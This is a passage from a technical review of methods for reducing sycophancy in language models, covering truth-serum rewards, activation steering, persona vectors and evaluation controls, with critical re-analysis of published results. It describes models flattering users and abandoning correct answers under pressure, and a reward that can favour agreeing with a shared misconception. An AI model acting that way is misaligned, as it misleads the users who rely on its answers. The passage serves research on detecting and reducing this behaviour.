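The share of 100 test questions on which the user's view changed SmolLM3-3B's answer fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy on neutral prompts fell by two percentage points. Three methods that trained on correct answers (synthetic data, pinpoint tuning and GRPO with a reward for correctness) ended with between 1% and 5% of answers changed by the user's view. With one run per method and only 100 questions, these differences are too small to rank the methods.

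Some of what the benchmark counts as sycophancy may be confusion about the question. In one published example, a user says that prenatal vitamins cause birth defects, and the question is whether pregnant people should take them. The untrained model reasons that the user's statement is false and then answers "false", which is the wrong answer to the question. Three published responses about the capital of Mongolia make the same mistake: they correctly reject the user's claim, but then give their verdict on that claim instead of the one in the question.

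Such confusion would cause errors mainly on questions whose correct answer is "true", because rejecting the user's claim gives the right answer when the correct answer is "false". Reporting results separately for the two groups of questions would show how much of the improvement comes from reduced sycophancy. The same doubt applies to every method tested on this benchmark, including the replication of Wei and colleagues' method.

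The reward also worked much less well on other models. Under the ordinary prompt, sycophancy rose by 1 to 3 points in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. It fell by 9 points in Phi-3-mini, but only after the researchers chose a version of the model by hand because their automatic rule had picked one that ignored the question. In a separate five-turn test, all five models held their position for longer, although a model that never changed its answer would also score well on two of the test's three parts.

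Several variants failed or gave puzzling results:

- With the information score alone, SmolLM3 settled on giving one answer to everything. Sycophancy rose by 24 points under the ordinary prompt.
- With the prediction score alone, sycophancy fell by 14 points, even though this score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. The researchers' theory can't explain this.
- Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which has stronger guarantees for small groups, raised sycophancy by 11 points. A randomised version had almost no effect.
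- Peer Truth Serum lowered sycophancy by 15 points without asking for predictions. It rewards a response for matching another one, and pays more when their shared answer has been rare in the past.

The researchers suspect that the extra reward for rarer answers reduces sycophancy, since only the standard method and Peer Truth Serum have it. They also note that the robust versions compare each response with only one or two others, which makes their rewards noisier and could explain the failures equally well.

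### When the model's own belief is wrong

None of these scores depends on which answer is correct. Suppose that, in the group of four above, "true" is a popular misconception and the user who says "false" is right. The three mistaken responses would still score 0.27 each and the correct one −0.82, so training would teach the model to keep its wrong answer when a user correctly disagrees.

The reward can also strengthen a misconception that the model and the user share. The paper's appendix describes a case in which 90% of the model's honest answers match the user's view, but the responses predict that answers will split evenly. Always giving the user's answer then earns an average information score of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for answering honestly. The proof that honesty earns more applies to the average over many questions, so it does not rule out individual cases like this one.

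The experiments hardly tested this weakness, because SmolLM3 answered about 97% of the benchmark's questions correctly when no user pushed a view. In a field where the model is right 60% of the time, it would often be rewarded for keeping a wrong answer. Before using the reward, developers should measure the model's accuracy without user pressure on a labelled sample from the intended field. They also need labels to detect when a model has settled on one answer.

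### What each method needs

| Method | Correct answers | Compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced DPO pairs | A right and a wrong answer to each question | Up to an hour on one GPU for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters | Weights |
| SMART | Needed for the rewards | Tree search, then reinforcement learning | Weights and token probabilities |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | None for training, a sample for checking | About 80 times that of supervised fine-tuning | Weights |

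Most of the extra compute for the Bayesian Truth Serum comes from reinforcement learning itself. GRPO with a reward for correctness used nearly three-quarters as much, because it also generates 64 responses per question. A developer who has an answer key should therefore start with supervised fine-tuning or balanced DPO pairs. SMART is worth its extra compute only if it beats them both when users' suggestions are wrong and when they are correct.

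The researchers recommend the Bayesian Truth Serum when labels are scarce and compute is plentiful, but the three published methods they compared it with all use labels. Irpan and colleagues' consistency training needs no labels and uses far less compute, though it also preserves the model's mistakes. Until someone compares the two directly, consistency training is the more sensible choice for a developer without labels.

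## Steering a model's activations away from agreement

Extracting a steering vector from a model can take less than five minutes on one GPU. Choosing where and how strongly to apply it is harder, because a vector strong enough to change a model's answers can also make them worse.

### The procedure

1. Collect pairs of completions to the same prompts. One completion agrees with the user without good reason and the other doesn't, but they should otherwise be as alike as possible.
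2. Run the model on every completion, record its residual-stream activations at one layer, and average the differences within pairs.
3. Subtract a multiple of this average from the activations at that layer while the model generates text.
4. Compare several layers and strengths on questions that played no part in step 2, then test the chosen setting on a third set of questions.

Let $h_\ell(x,y)$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ after the model has read prompt $x$ and completion $y$. With $n$ pairs, each made up of an agreeing completion $a_i$ and an independent one $b_i$, the vector and the intervention are

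$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[h_\ell(x_i,a_i) - h_\ell(x_i,b_i)\right], \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

A negative $\alpha$ should reduce agreement.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and there are two pairs of completions. In the first pair, the agreeing completion gives (4, 3) and the independent one gives (2, 2), a difference of (2, 1). In the second pair, they give (3, 1) and (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). The average difference is $v$ = (2, 0). The differences in the second number were unrelated to agreement, so they cancelled out. If the agreeing completions had also been consistently warmer in tone, $v$ would have included part of that warmth, and subtracting $v$ would make the model's replies colder.

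Suppose later layers compute the log-odds of agreeing by subtracting 2.5 from the first number. A prompt with activation (3.5, 1) then has log-odds of 1, so the model agrees 73% of the time. With $\alpha = -1$, the activation becomes (1.5, 1) and agreement falls to 27%. A prompt that starts at (1.5, 1) moves by the same amount, to (−0.5, 1), and agreement falls from 27% to 5%. Adding a fixed vector takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies as a main limitation of the method. The shift is also the same whether the user is right or wrong.

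### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), often cited in later papers as Rimsky et al., established this procedure for sycophancy in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each pair of prompts repeated one of Perez and colleagues' two-option opinion questions, followed in one prompt by the letter that matched the user's view and in the other by the letter that didn't. They averaged the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs, which made the vector less noisy than an earlier method's, which came from a single pair. They added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt.

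The table shows the results for Llama 2. The free-text ratings come from GPT-4, on a scale that ends at 10.

| Measure | Subtracting the vector | No steering | Adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the agreeing answer (13B) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy in free text (7B) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Probability of the correct answer, two-option MMLU (13B) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

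The multiple-choice effect is small, and adding the vector also lowered agreement when it should have raised it. A bias towards one answer letter could explain this. Yang and colleagues found that steering SmolLM3 at some layers pushed it towards one letter, whatever that letter meant. Suppose a model gives the agreeing answer a probability of 63% on every question, and steering adds 1 to the log-odds of A. The probability rises to 82% where A is the agreeing answer and falls to 39% where B is, averaging 60% across the two answer orders. An equal push towards B gives the same average. An evaluator should therefore test both adding and subtracting the vector, and look at the two answer orders separately.

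Steering with the vector could both raise and lower sycophancy in free text, which is better evidence that the vector captured something about agreement. Fine-tuning the model on the same multiple-choice data to give non-sycophantic answers left its free-text score unchanged at 0.58 out of 10. However, that score left little sycophancy to remove, and Panickssery and colleagues hadn't optimised the fine-tuning. They also compared layers on the same 50 test questions that they used to report the multiple-choice results, which tends to overstate how well the chosen layer works.

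The model's MMLU score fell from 0.63 to 0.58, which they describe as insignificant. But guessing between two options would score 0.50, so the model lost more than a third of its margin over guessing.

A newer test of the same basic method shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, asked Qwen2.5 7B to choose between a principled reply and a sycophantic one to everyday dilemmas. They extracted a vector from 45 items and tested it on another 45. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to a reported 75.8%, while the share of the remaining failures that they call hedged sycophancy (avoiding disagreement through cautious wording) grew from 27% to 64%. The percentages correspond to these counts:

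| Type of failure | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional framing | 7 | 2 |
| Fluency bias | 1 | 0 |
| Hedged sycophancy | 4 | 7 |
| Tone penalty | 3 | 2 |
| Total, out of 45 | 15 | 11 |

Eleven failures give an accuracy of 75.6%, so the printed figure seems to be wrong. The improvement is a net four items, and hedged sycophancy grew by three. Even if steering corrected four answers and spoiled none, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Beacon's protocol also has the tested model classify its own mistakes, so steering may have changed the labels as well as the choices. Steering may plausibly remove open flattery and leave hedging behind, but these counts can't establish that.

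### What too much strength does

In the two-dimensional example, $\alpha = -3$ would move the first number from 3.5 to −2.5, although the values in the pairs ranged only from 1 to 4. Later layers were never trained on such an activation. They also rescale their input, so adding a large vector shrinks the original content. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original activation, the content shrinks to 71% of its former size when the two are equally long, and to 32% when the added vector is three times as long. The activations at every position then become similar, which probably explains why oversteered models tend to repeat themselves.

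Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) report in *Playing Devil's Advocate* that Qwen 3 32B, when steered at high strength, wrote "the truth that is the truth" over and over. They had set aside half of their questions for tuning, but they chose the strength using only the sycophancy score and so selected a setting that made the output incoherent. The selection rule needs a second condition, such as a minimum level of coherence.

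Steering strengths don't carry over between models. Kelkar and colleagues used vectors of length 1 with a strength of 2,000 for Gemma 2 27B but 200 for Qwen, whose activations are smaller at the chosen layer. Strengths are easier to compare as fractions of the typical activation length.

Steering can damage a model well before its text becomes nonsense, and some of this damage looks like reduced sycophancy. Kelkar and colleagues steered both models with random vectors of the same length as their sycophancy vectors. The random vectors hardly changed the preference for agreeing answers on Gemma but reduced it considerably on Qwen. Kelkar and colleagues report that the sycophancy vector's effect on Qwen was not much larger than the random vectors' average effect. Part of the apparent success on Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

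Yang and colleagues check for damage from steering by measuring perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text) on both ordinary passages and the steered model's output. The ordinary passages matter because repetitive output is easy to predict, so its perplexity can be deceptively low.

### Steering a few attention heads

A developer can disturb the model less by changing only the components that carry the user's objection to the answer. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained a linear probe on each attention head to distinguish replies that abandon a correct answer from replies that keep it. They ranked the heads by the probe's accuracy and steered the best ones, most of them in the middle layers, with

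$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $w$ holds the probe's weights and $\sigma$ sets the scale, normally the standard deviation of activations along that direction. The probe identifies promising locations before any steering takes place, whereas contrastive activation addition has to try each layer.

The test challenged answers to TruthfulQA questions by plainly expressing doubt. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions. The following counts, calculated from that size, show how many of the initially correct answers were abandoned.

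| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 86 | 44 of 85 |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 42 of 103 | 36 of 96 |
| Random direction, attention heads | 37 of 82 | 38 of 89 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 35 of 85 | 38 of 86 |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 31 of 90 | 21 of 84 |

Steering the heads cut Llama's yielding rate from 52% to 25%, far more than a random direction did. Gemma's rate fell from 41% to 34%, which could easily be due to chance. Gemma's accuracy after the challenge rose more convincingly, from 70 correct answers to 88, but ten of the 18 extra correct answers were to questions it had initially got wrong. Correcting those mistakes is an improvement, but it doesn't show resistance to pressure.

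Steering the residual stream along the probe's direction worked no better than steering it along a random one, even though the probe was 99.6% accurate on Gemma. A probe may be detecting the apology in a sycophantic reply, and changing that signal would not necessarily change the answer. Genadi and colleagues suggest that attention heads respond better to steering because they move information between tokens. The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's doubt and the model's apology.

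Steering the MLP layers gave worse results. When Genadi and colleagues steered four of them at once in Llama, accuracy on the first answer, before any challenge, fell from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several MLP layers also often produced incoherent or repetitive text.

Steering the heads helped less on other question sets. Llama's yielding rate fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU, about as much as with the simple instruction, and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC's science questions. Head steering suits a developer whose main problem is that the model abandons its answers when challenged, and who can modify individual heads in the serving code.

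### Steering away from influential words

Attribution-guided steering begins by asking which words in the prompt drove the model's answer. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, gave five 8-billion-parameter models multiple-choice questions from MMLU along with a fictitious professor's endorsement of a wrong answer. Their method has four steps:

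1. Find prompts on which the model follows the professor.
2. Use integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's output score among the input tokens, to find the five tokens that contributed most.
3. Replace those tokens with blanks, run the model again, and record how its last activation changes.
4. Average these changes over up to 50 prompts, and use the result as the steering vector.

In four of the five models, sycophantic answers depended more on the professor's claim, relative to the credentials, than correct answers did. Moving the claim later in the prompt without changing the wording raised sycophancy by up to 9.9 percentage points.

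Steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 combinations of model and prompt layout. Sycophancy fell most in Llama 3.0 8B Instruct, from 96.1% to 25.1%. The lowest rates for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were 25.3% and 24.3%. Nguyen and colleagues interpret these similar rates as a sign that steering had largely suppressed deference.

There is a less flattering explanation. Each question appears three times, once with each wrong option endorsed. A model that ignores the professor gives the same answer all three times, and if that answer is wrong it matches the professor's claim once. With accuracy $A$, its sycophancy rate is therefore

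$$\frac{1-A}{3}$$

A model that ignored the professor and answered 70% of the questions correctly would score 10%. If such a model scored 25%, its accuracy would also be 25%, the same as from guessing or always choosing the same letter. Three steered results, from two different models, are all 24.3%. Always choosing one letter would produce that figure if that letter were the right answer to 77 of the 285 questions. A model that still knew the answers but sometimes deferred to the professor could also score about 25%. Accuracy after steering would distinguish these possibilities, but the published results don't include it.

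Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the lowest sycophancy rate on 72 of the evaluation prompts, without requiring the model to still answer correctly, which made a collapse more likely to go unnoticed. They also extracted the vectors from the evaluation prompts, so the results don't show that the method works on new questions. Anyone repeating it should try both signs, because the printed formula adds a vector that, by construction, points towards the influence of the professor's words. For now, the attribution step is more useful for finding what triggers deference than the steering step is for removing it.

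### Features that grow with sycophancy

A contrastive vector combines all the differences between the two sets of completions. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) try to separate these differences with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Theirs has 65,536 features, about 91 of which are active on a typical input.

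Llama 3.1 8B wrote a neutral reply to each prompt, rewrote it three times to be more sycophantic each time, and then rewrote the neutral reply three times in the opposite direction. The researchers kept only features whose average activation never fell from one level of sycophancy to the next. A feature that differs between two sets of replies by chance is less likely to pass this test. To steer the model, they either set the activations of the chosen sycophantic features to zero ("clamping") or subtracted from them.

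The score below is the share of three ELEPHANT criteria (validation, indirectness and accepting the user's framing) that a judge found in replies to 50 prompts.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Cascading features, best clamping setting | 0.33 |
| Cascading features, best subtraction setting | 0.37 |
| Persona vector | 0.43 |
| Ordinary contrastive features | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| Anti-sycophancy instructions in the prompt | 0.33 to 0.37 |

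The 0.33 is the best score from ten settings, whose scores ranged up to 0.48, so the advantage over persona vectors would probably shrink on fresh prompts. The comparison also lacks a score for the unsteered model, so the size of the reduction is unknown. A written instruction did just as well and is much easier to try. But instructions can backfire. In the Beacon study, prompts tailored to each model's weaknesses cut Gemma 2 27B's accuracy from 93% to 61%.

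Cascading features are attractive mainly because a developer can inspect what the intervention removes. Some of the selected features have plausible labels, such as formal honorific greetings, but another is labeled "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities". The method requires a sparse autoencoder for the model. Only one layer of Llama 3.1 8B had a public autoencoder, so Bohacek and colleagues couldn't choose the layer freely.

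### Persona vectors, at run time and during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their software takes a written description of a trait, generates replies that show the trait and replies that don't, and filters them. The persona vector is the average difference in activations between the two sets. The method suits developers who have no labelled examples of sycophancy.

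Kelkar and colleagues reused vectors that other researchers had extracted for general roles. Steering towards Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate achieved on average 68% of the contrastive vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. However, a role's name doesn't reliably indicate which way to steer. Steering towards two other roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen only steering away from them did. Ready-made vectors save the work of extraction but still need tuning on sycophancy data.

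Persona vectors can also be used during training. In preventative steering, a developer adds the sycophancy vector while fine-tuning the model on data that might teach sycophancy, then removes the vector. In the earlier example, suppose the data would raise the first number from 1.5 to 3.5. If the vector already supplies the extra 2, training puts little pressure on the weights to produce it, so the number should stay near 1.5 once the vector is removed. This method suits developers who have to train on conversations full of flattery, but it isn't meant to remove sycophancy that the model already has.

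Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the idea by fine-tuning three models on sycophantic data, which left their sycophancy scores at 89% or higher. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, the scores were 27.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, 59.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and 76.4% for Qwen2.5 14B. The protection was partial, but coherence held steady and MMLU accuracy changed little. Subtracting the vector at run time brought sycophancy below 6%, but they did this on the original models, which were far less sycophantic to begin with, so the results don't show which method is better.

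Preventative steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, but not in a consistent direction. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama and fell from 20% to 14% in the smaller Qwen model. The larger Qwen model's compliance was unchanged on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on unsafe prompts from another benchmark, XSTest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these shifts may be noise. Coherence and MMLU scores did not reflect the shifts, so a developer who steers during training should test refusals separately, on more than one benchmark.

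## Testing whether a steering direction is specific to sycophancy

When steering makes a model agree less with its users, there are three possible reasons. The vector may represent deference to the user, which is what the developer wants to remove. It may represent agreement in general, so that the model also stops agreeing with users who are right. Or the vector's direction may not matter, because any change of that size to the model's activations would alter its answers. A test in which the user is always wrong can't distinguish between these, but the following tests can.

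| Test | If the vector carries deference | If it carries agreement in general | If it only disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states an opinion and, in a separate conversation, the opposite one | Agreement falls on both | Agreement falls on both | Unpredictable |
| The user states something true | Little change | Agreement falls | Agreement may fall |
| The prompt contains a true statement that no user endorses | No change | Agreement falls | Agreement may fall |
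| A random vector of the same length replaces the real one | Little effect | Little effect | Similar effect |

The first test also shows whether the model is sycophantic to begin with. A model that agrees when a user says cats are better pets than dogs may be biased toward cats, but if it also agrees when a user says the reverse, it is following the user.

### Agreement with both sides

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, ran most of these tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 25 topics with two contradictory statements each. Buchan told the model to act as a friend in casual conversation, presented one statement as the user's view and asked for a yes or no. Each prompt was repeated 20 times with random sampling. On seven topics, mostly matters of taste, the model usually agreed with both statements, 93% of the time on average.

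The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before disagreeing answers minus the average before agreeing ones. Buchan multiplied this vector by two and added it while the model answered.

| Pair of statements | Example | Change in agreement with the first | Change in agreement with the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste | Cats or dogs are better pets | −92% | −75% |
| Opinions that training may favour | Remote or office work is better | −65% | −25% |
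| Misconception and its correction | Humans use 10% or most of their brains | −24% | −20% |
| False and true versions of a fact | The earth is flat or round | Near zero throughout | −20% |

Steering made the model less willing to affirm that the earth is round, that the moon landing was real and that vaccines do not cause autism. Testing only the false versions of these claims would have missed this, because the model already rejected them. The vector therefore affects more than deference. A random vector's effects on sycophantic and factual agreement differed by only 7 points, compared with 75 for this vector, so general disruption to the model explains little of the result.

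Buchan also rejects the idea that the vector pushes equally against all agreement. On sycophantic topics and true facts with similar starting levels of agreement (93% and 96%), agreement fell by 89% and 14%, respectively. But 20 yes-or-no answers give only a crude measure of how likely a model is to agree. A statement it affirms 95% of the time and one it affirms 99.9% of the time can both score 20 out of 20. If steering subtracts 5 from the log-odds of each, the first falls to 11% and the second only to 87%. An equal push could therefore produce the same gap if the model starts with higher log-odds of agreeing with facts than with opinions about pets. Recording the probability of "yes" directly would help settle this.

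The results were more worrying with a prompt that dropped the casual persona and simply asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Even without steering, the model agreed on the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time. Steering at half the earlier strength cut its agreement with three true statements from 100% to 70%, while the same steering under the casual prompt left agreement at 97%. Each figure is based on about 30 answers, but the side effect seems to have been largest where there was almost no sycophancy to remove, which is a concern for any vector applied to every request.

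Buchan then compared the activations that precede sycophantic and factual agreement, using the ten directions along which each group varied most. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the two sets of directions overlapped by 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations, so the two kinds of agreement lie in different regions. However, the steering vector projected almost equally onto both regions, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic one and 33% in the factual one. Buchan concludes that being able to detect a distinction in a model's activations does not guarantee being able to control it by changing them.

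The different regions may simply reflect different subject matter. The sycophantic answers were mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, and the factual ones about things like vaccines and evolution. The random splits mixed these subjects, so they can't show how much of the separation comes from subject matter. Comparing half of the sycophantic topics with the other half would be a better control.

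### A protocol for checking a direction

A direction can also be an artefact of the sample. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then challenged their answers by simply expressing doubt, claiming expertise, appealing to emotion or citing other people's opinions. The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases. The researchers then looked in the activations just before the second answer for a direction that distinguished caving from holding firm.

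In a pilot with 52 replies from Qwen, the direction ranked a random caving reply above a random firm one 81% of the time on the questions used to extract it, but only 53% of the time on other questions. Guessing would give 50%. Each activation contained 1,536 numbers, far more than there were replies, so the direction could easily overfit.

Their protocol is easy to reuse:

1. Label each reply by the answer the model finally commits to. A search for the correct answer's name fails on replies such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus". In this study, such a search understated caving by about 18 points in Qwen and 24 in Llama.
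2. Use questions on which the model caved to some challenges and resisted others. Take the difference within each question, then average. This keeps the direction from picking up which subjects the model finds hard.
3. Test the direction on whole questions left out of the extraction. Leaving out single replies isn't enough, because replies to the same question share most of their text.
4. Shuffle the labels within each question and repeat the entire procedure, 20 times in this study. The scores show what the method finds in meaningless labels.
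5. Run the procedure on a difference that certainly exists, such as whether the prompt contains a challenge at all.
6. Set the pass mark in advance. Theirs was a ranking score of 0.70 that was also at least two standard deviations above the shuffled average.
7. If the direction passes, steer with it on a separate set of questions.

With the full sample, Qwen scored 0.582 and Llama 0.548. The two-standard-deviation thresholds from shuffled labels were 0.574 for Qwen and 0.581 for Llama, so only Qwen exceeded its threshold, by 0.008. Even Qwen's score may be inflated, because it comes from the best of 28 layers, while the shuffled average of 0.504 suggests that the shuffled scores were not selected the same way. The control direction scored 1.000 in both models.

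That control is very easy, so it shows that the code works but not that it could find a faint direction. Since both directions failed, Aamir and Bin Adil did not steer with them. Their protocol assumes that a direction must predict caving before it can change caving, which may not be true. Steps 3 and 4 are worth doing in any case. A developer who reaches step 7 should add true statements and a random vector, because the first six steps don't test whether the direction is specific to sycophancy.

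### Evidence for separate directions

Vennemeyer and colleagues found a much cleaner separation between behaviours. They used sums and simple factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for agreeing with true claims and with false claims were almost identical (a cosine of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction), but by layer 25 the cosine was 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both in all layers. Steering along the sycophantic direction, the one for agreeing with false claims, changed that behaviour by 16.6 points, averaged over layers, and the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most.

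However, this steering test left little room for any other outcome. Before steering, the model already agreed with practically all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so when the researchers added the sycophantic vector, only agreement with false claims could rise much. A vector for agreement in general would have produced the same pattern. The reverse test has the same problem, because they subtracted the genuine-agreement vector when sycophantic agreement was already near zero and couldn't fall much further.

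Two of their other results are more convincing. Steering remained selective after they removed the directions for the other two behaviours from the activations, which should also have removed any component the two kinds of agreement shared. They also steered on TruthfulQA questions, where about half of the replies endorsed a user's misconception before steering. Sycophantic agreement could therefore have risen or fallen substantially, but the genuine-agreement vector still had 2.9 times as much effect on its target as on the other behaviours.

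The sycophantic vector's ratio of 4.5 on the same questions is less impressive than it looks, because only 6.2% of the original replies agreed with a true claim and that figure couldn't fall far. If steering had halved both kinds of agreement, the ratio would have been about 8. Overall, the evidence that praise is separate from agreement is strong, and the evidence for two kinds of agreement is reasonable. But the controlled experiments only increased sycophantic agreement, so they don't show that subtracting the vector would remove sycophantic agreement without side effects.

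### Vectors for doubt and scrutiny

Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, measured by the change in log-odds. The order reverses when the measure is the number of answers changed, with Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate averaging 103% in Gemma and 62% in Qwen. The role vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the targeted one, so steering does not have to use one particular direction.

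There is little evidence for Aamir and Bin Adil's description of these vectors as preserving accuracy when the user is correct. Kelkar and colleagues tested eight true and eight false claims, in Qwen only. The model gave the correct fact in all 16 cases when steered with Skeptic or Judge, but it also did so with the targeted vector and with no steering. With Devil's Advocate, it did so in 13 cases, and the other three were unclear. The AI grader was not blinded to the vector used, and it gave credit whenever the correct fact appeared, even alongside misleading agreement. The sample was also small enough that a vector that spoiled 14% of replies to true claims would have about a 30% chance of spoiling none of the eight.

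In Qwen, the random vectors cast doubt on the roles as well as on the targeted vector. They produced about 39% of the roles' average effect, and the roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond them, compared with at least 2.5 in Gemma. Part of Qwen's improvement may therefore come from disruption, even though it passed the test with true claims. The direction clearly mattered in Gemma, but that model was not tested with true claims.

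### How strongly a model can be steered

Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, mainly studied assistants that defer to stored memories of a user's beliefs. They also measured how strongly four models could be steered before their text broke down. They added a unit vector, multiplied by $\alpha$, at layer 20 and the layers on either side, and called a setting usable if at most 20% of the answers were repetitive, empty or nearly empty.

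| Model | Usable values of $\alpha$ | Values that caused problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | Breakdown at −6 and from 6 upwards |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5 | Over the limit at −6 and in most conditions at 6, breakdown from 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −6 to 30 (the whole range tested) | None |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −6 to 30 (the whole range tested) | Most answers hit the length limit at 6 and above |

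These ranges apply only near layer 20. When the researchers used each model's largest coefficient at layer 16 or earlier, at least 62% of the answers were unusable in every model. This is likely because activations are shorter in early layers. Buchan measured an average length of about 5 in Llama 3 8B, apparently at layer 8, so a steering vector of length 6 would be longer than the average activation there.

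Readable output is necessary but not enough to show that a steering direction is specific to sycophancy. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues made 600 comparisons between negative and zero $\alpha$, and none showed a significant reduction in sycophancy after correction for multiple testing. At $\alpha = -6$, Llama seemed to improve at some layers, but its accuracy there was only 3% to 15%. They used no random-vector or true-statement control, and they acknowledge that any reduction could partly reflect general disagreement.

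### Why the results conflict

The most important difference between the studies is probably what each one compared. Buchan compared all agreement with all disagreement, so the vector necessarily included agreement in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues put agreement with true claims on the non-sycophantic side of the comparison, which cancels some of the general agreement. Aamir and Bin Adil compared replies to the same question, leaving only whatever made one challenge work better than another.

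The studies also differ in when they read activations. Buchan and Aamir and Bin Adil read them before the model answered, when the outcome is harder to predict. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, read them after the answer, as did Vennemeyer and colleagues. Activations read after the answer partly reflect the answer's wording. For factual sycophancy in Gemma 3 12B, a classifier given only the text scored 0.97, compared with 0.98 for a probe on the activations.

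Layer depth may matter too. Buchan steered at layer 8, and in Vennemeyer and colleagues' model the two kinds of agreement were still almost indistinguishable at that layer. But Buchan's vector was not specific to sycophancy at layer 16 either, and it had hardly any effect at layer 24, so steering at a later layer may not be enough.

Results also differ between models when the method is the same. Baez and colleagues made one vector from examples of users insisting on false claims and another from examples of users insisting on opinions, then tested each vector on both tasks. The table shows how much steering could change the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

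| Model and task | Vector from the same task | Vector from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, false claims | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 12B, opinions | 80 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, false claims | 22 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 59 | 19 |

The two vectors were closely aligned in Gemma (cosine 0.84) and almost unrelated in Llama (−0.11). Applying them separately in Llama reduced sycophancy to 9% on false claims and 7% on opinions, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined vector. No user in this data makes a true factual claim, so the direction that Gemma's two tasks share could be deference or agreement in general. A developer steering Gemma would still need to test the steered model with users who are right.

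## Keeping the model willing to accept good corrections

Tests with true statements show whether a model still agrees with users who are right, but not whether it will change a wrong answer when given evidence. Ma and colleagues measured the latter by training four open models to resist pressure, to update on evidence, or to do both.

They built the training pairs from each model's own answers on four datasets: TruthfulQA, PopQA (obscure people and works), EX-FEVER (true/false claims to check) and AQuA (numerical problems). The pressure pairs teach a model to keep a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. The evidence pairs teach it to correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note. Joint training uses both sets. The table shows how DPO changed Llama 3.1 8B on held-out questions. Each cell gives the percentage-point changes in yielding rate, updating rate with a neutral note,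 and updating rate when the user presents the note as their own claim, in that order.

| Training pairs | TruthfulQA | PopQA | EX-FEVER | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | −26.6 / +0.1 / −3.0 | −41.9 / +9.6 / +11.3 | −32.9 / −53.7 / −48.9 | −25.9 / −18.3 / −53.2 |
| Evidence | +20.7 / +7.8 / +7.7 | −26.4 / +11.5 / +18.8 | +4.2 / −12.5 / +9.1 | +11.7 / +15.0 / −3.0 |
| Both | −20.8 / +11.9 / +11.9 | −46.9 / +13.5 / +20.1 | −26.4 / +0.9 / +9.7 | +11.1 / +7.3 / −0.2 |

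On EX-FEVER, pressure training helps the model keep its correct answers but makes it much less likely to accept good corrections. The untrained model corrected about 80% of its errors when given a neutral note and 56% when given the user's version, so falls of this size would leave roughly 26% and 8%. If the model faced 1,000 such questions and started with its usual 63% accuracy, training would preserve about 206 correct answers under pressure and lose about 201 corrections when evidence is available. This estimate leaves out a 7.1-point fall in neutral accuracy.

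On AQuA, updating fell by 18 points with a neutral note and by 53 when the user presented the same note. The pressure message and the user's version of the note both begin with "I think", so the model may have learned to dismiss messages that start that way. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since pressure training alone improved all three rates on PopQA.

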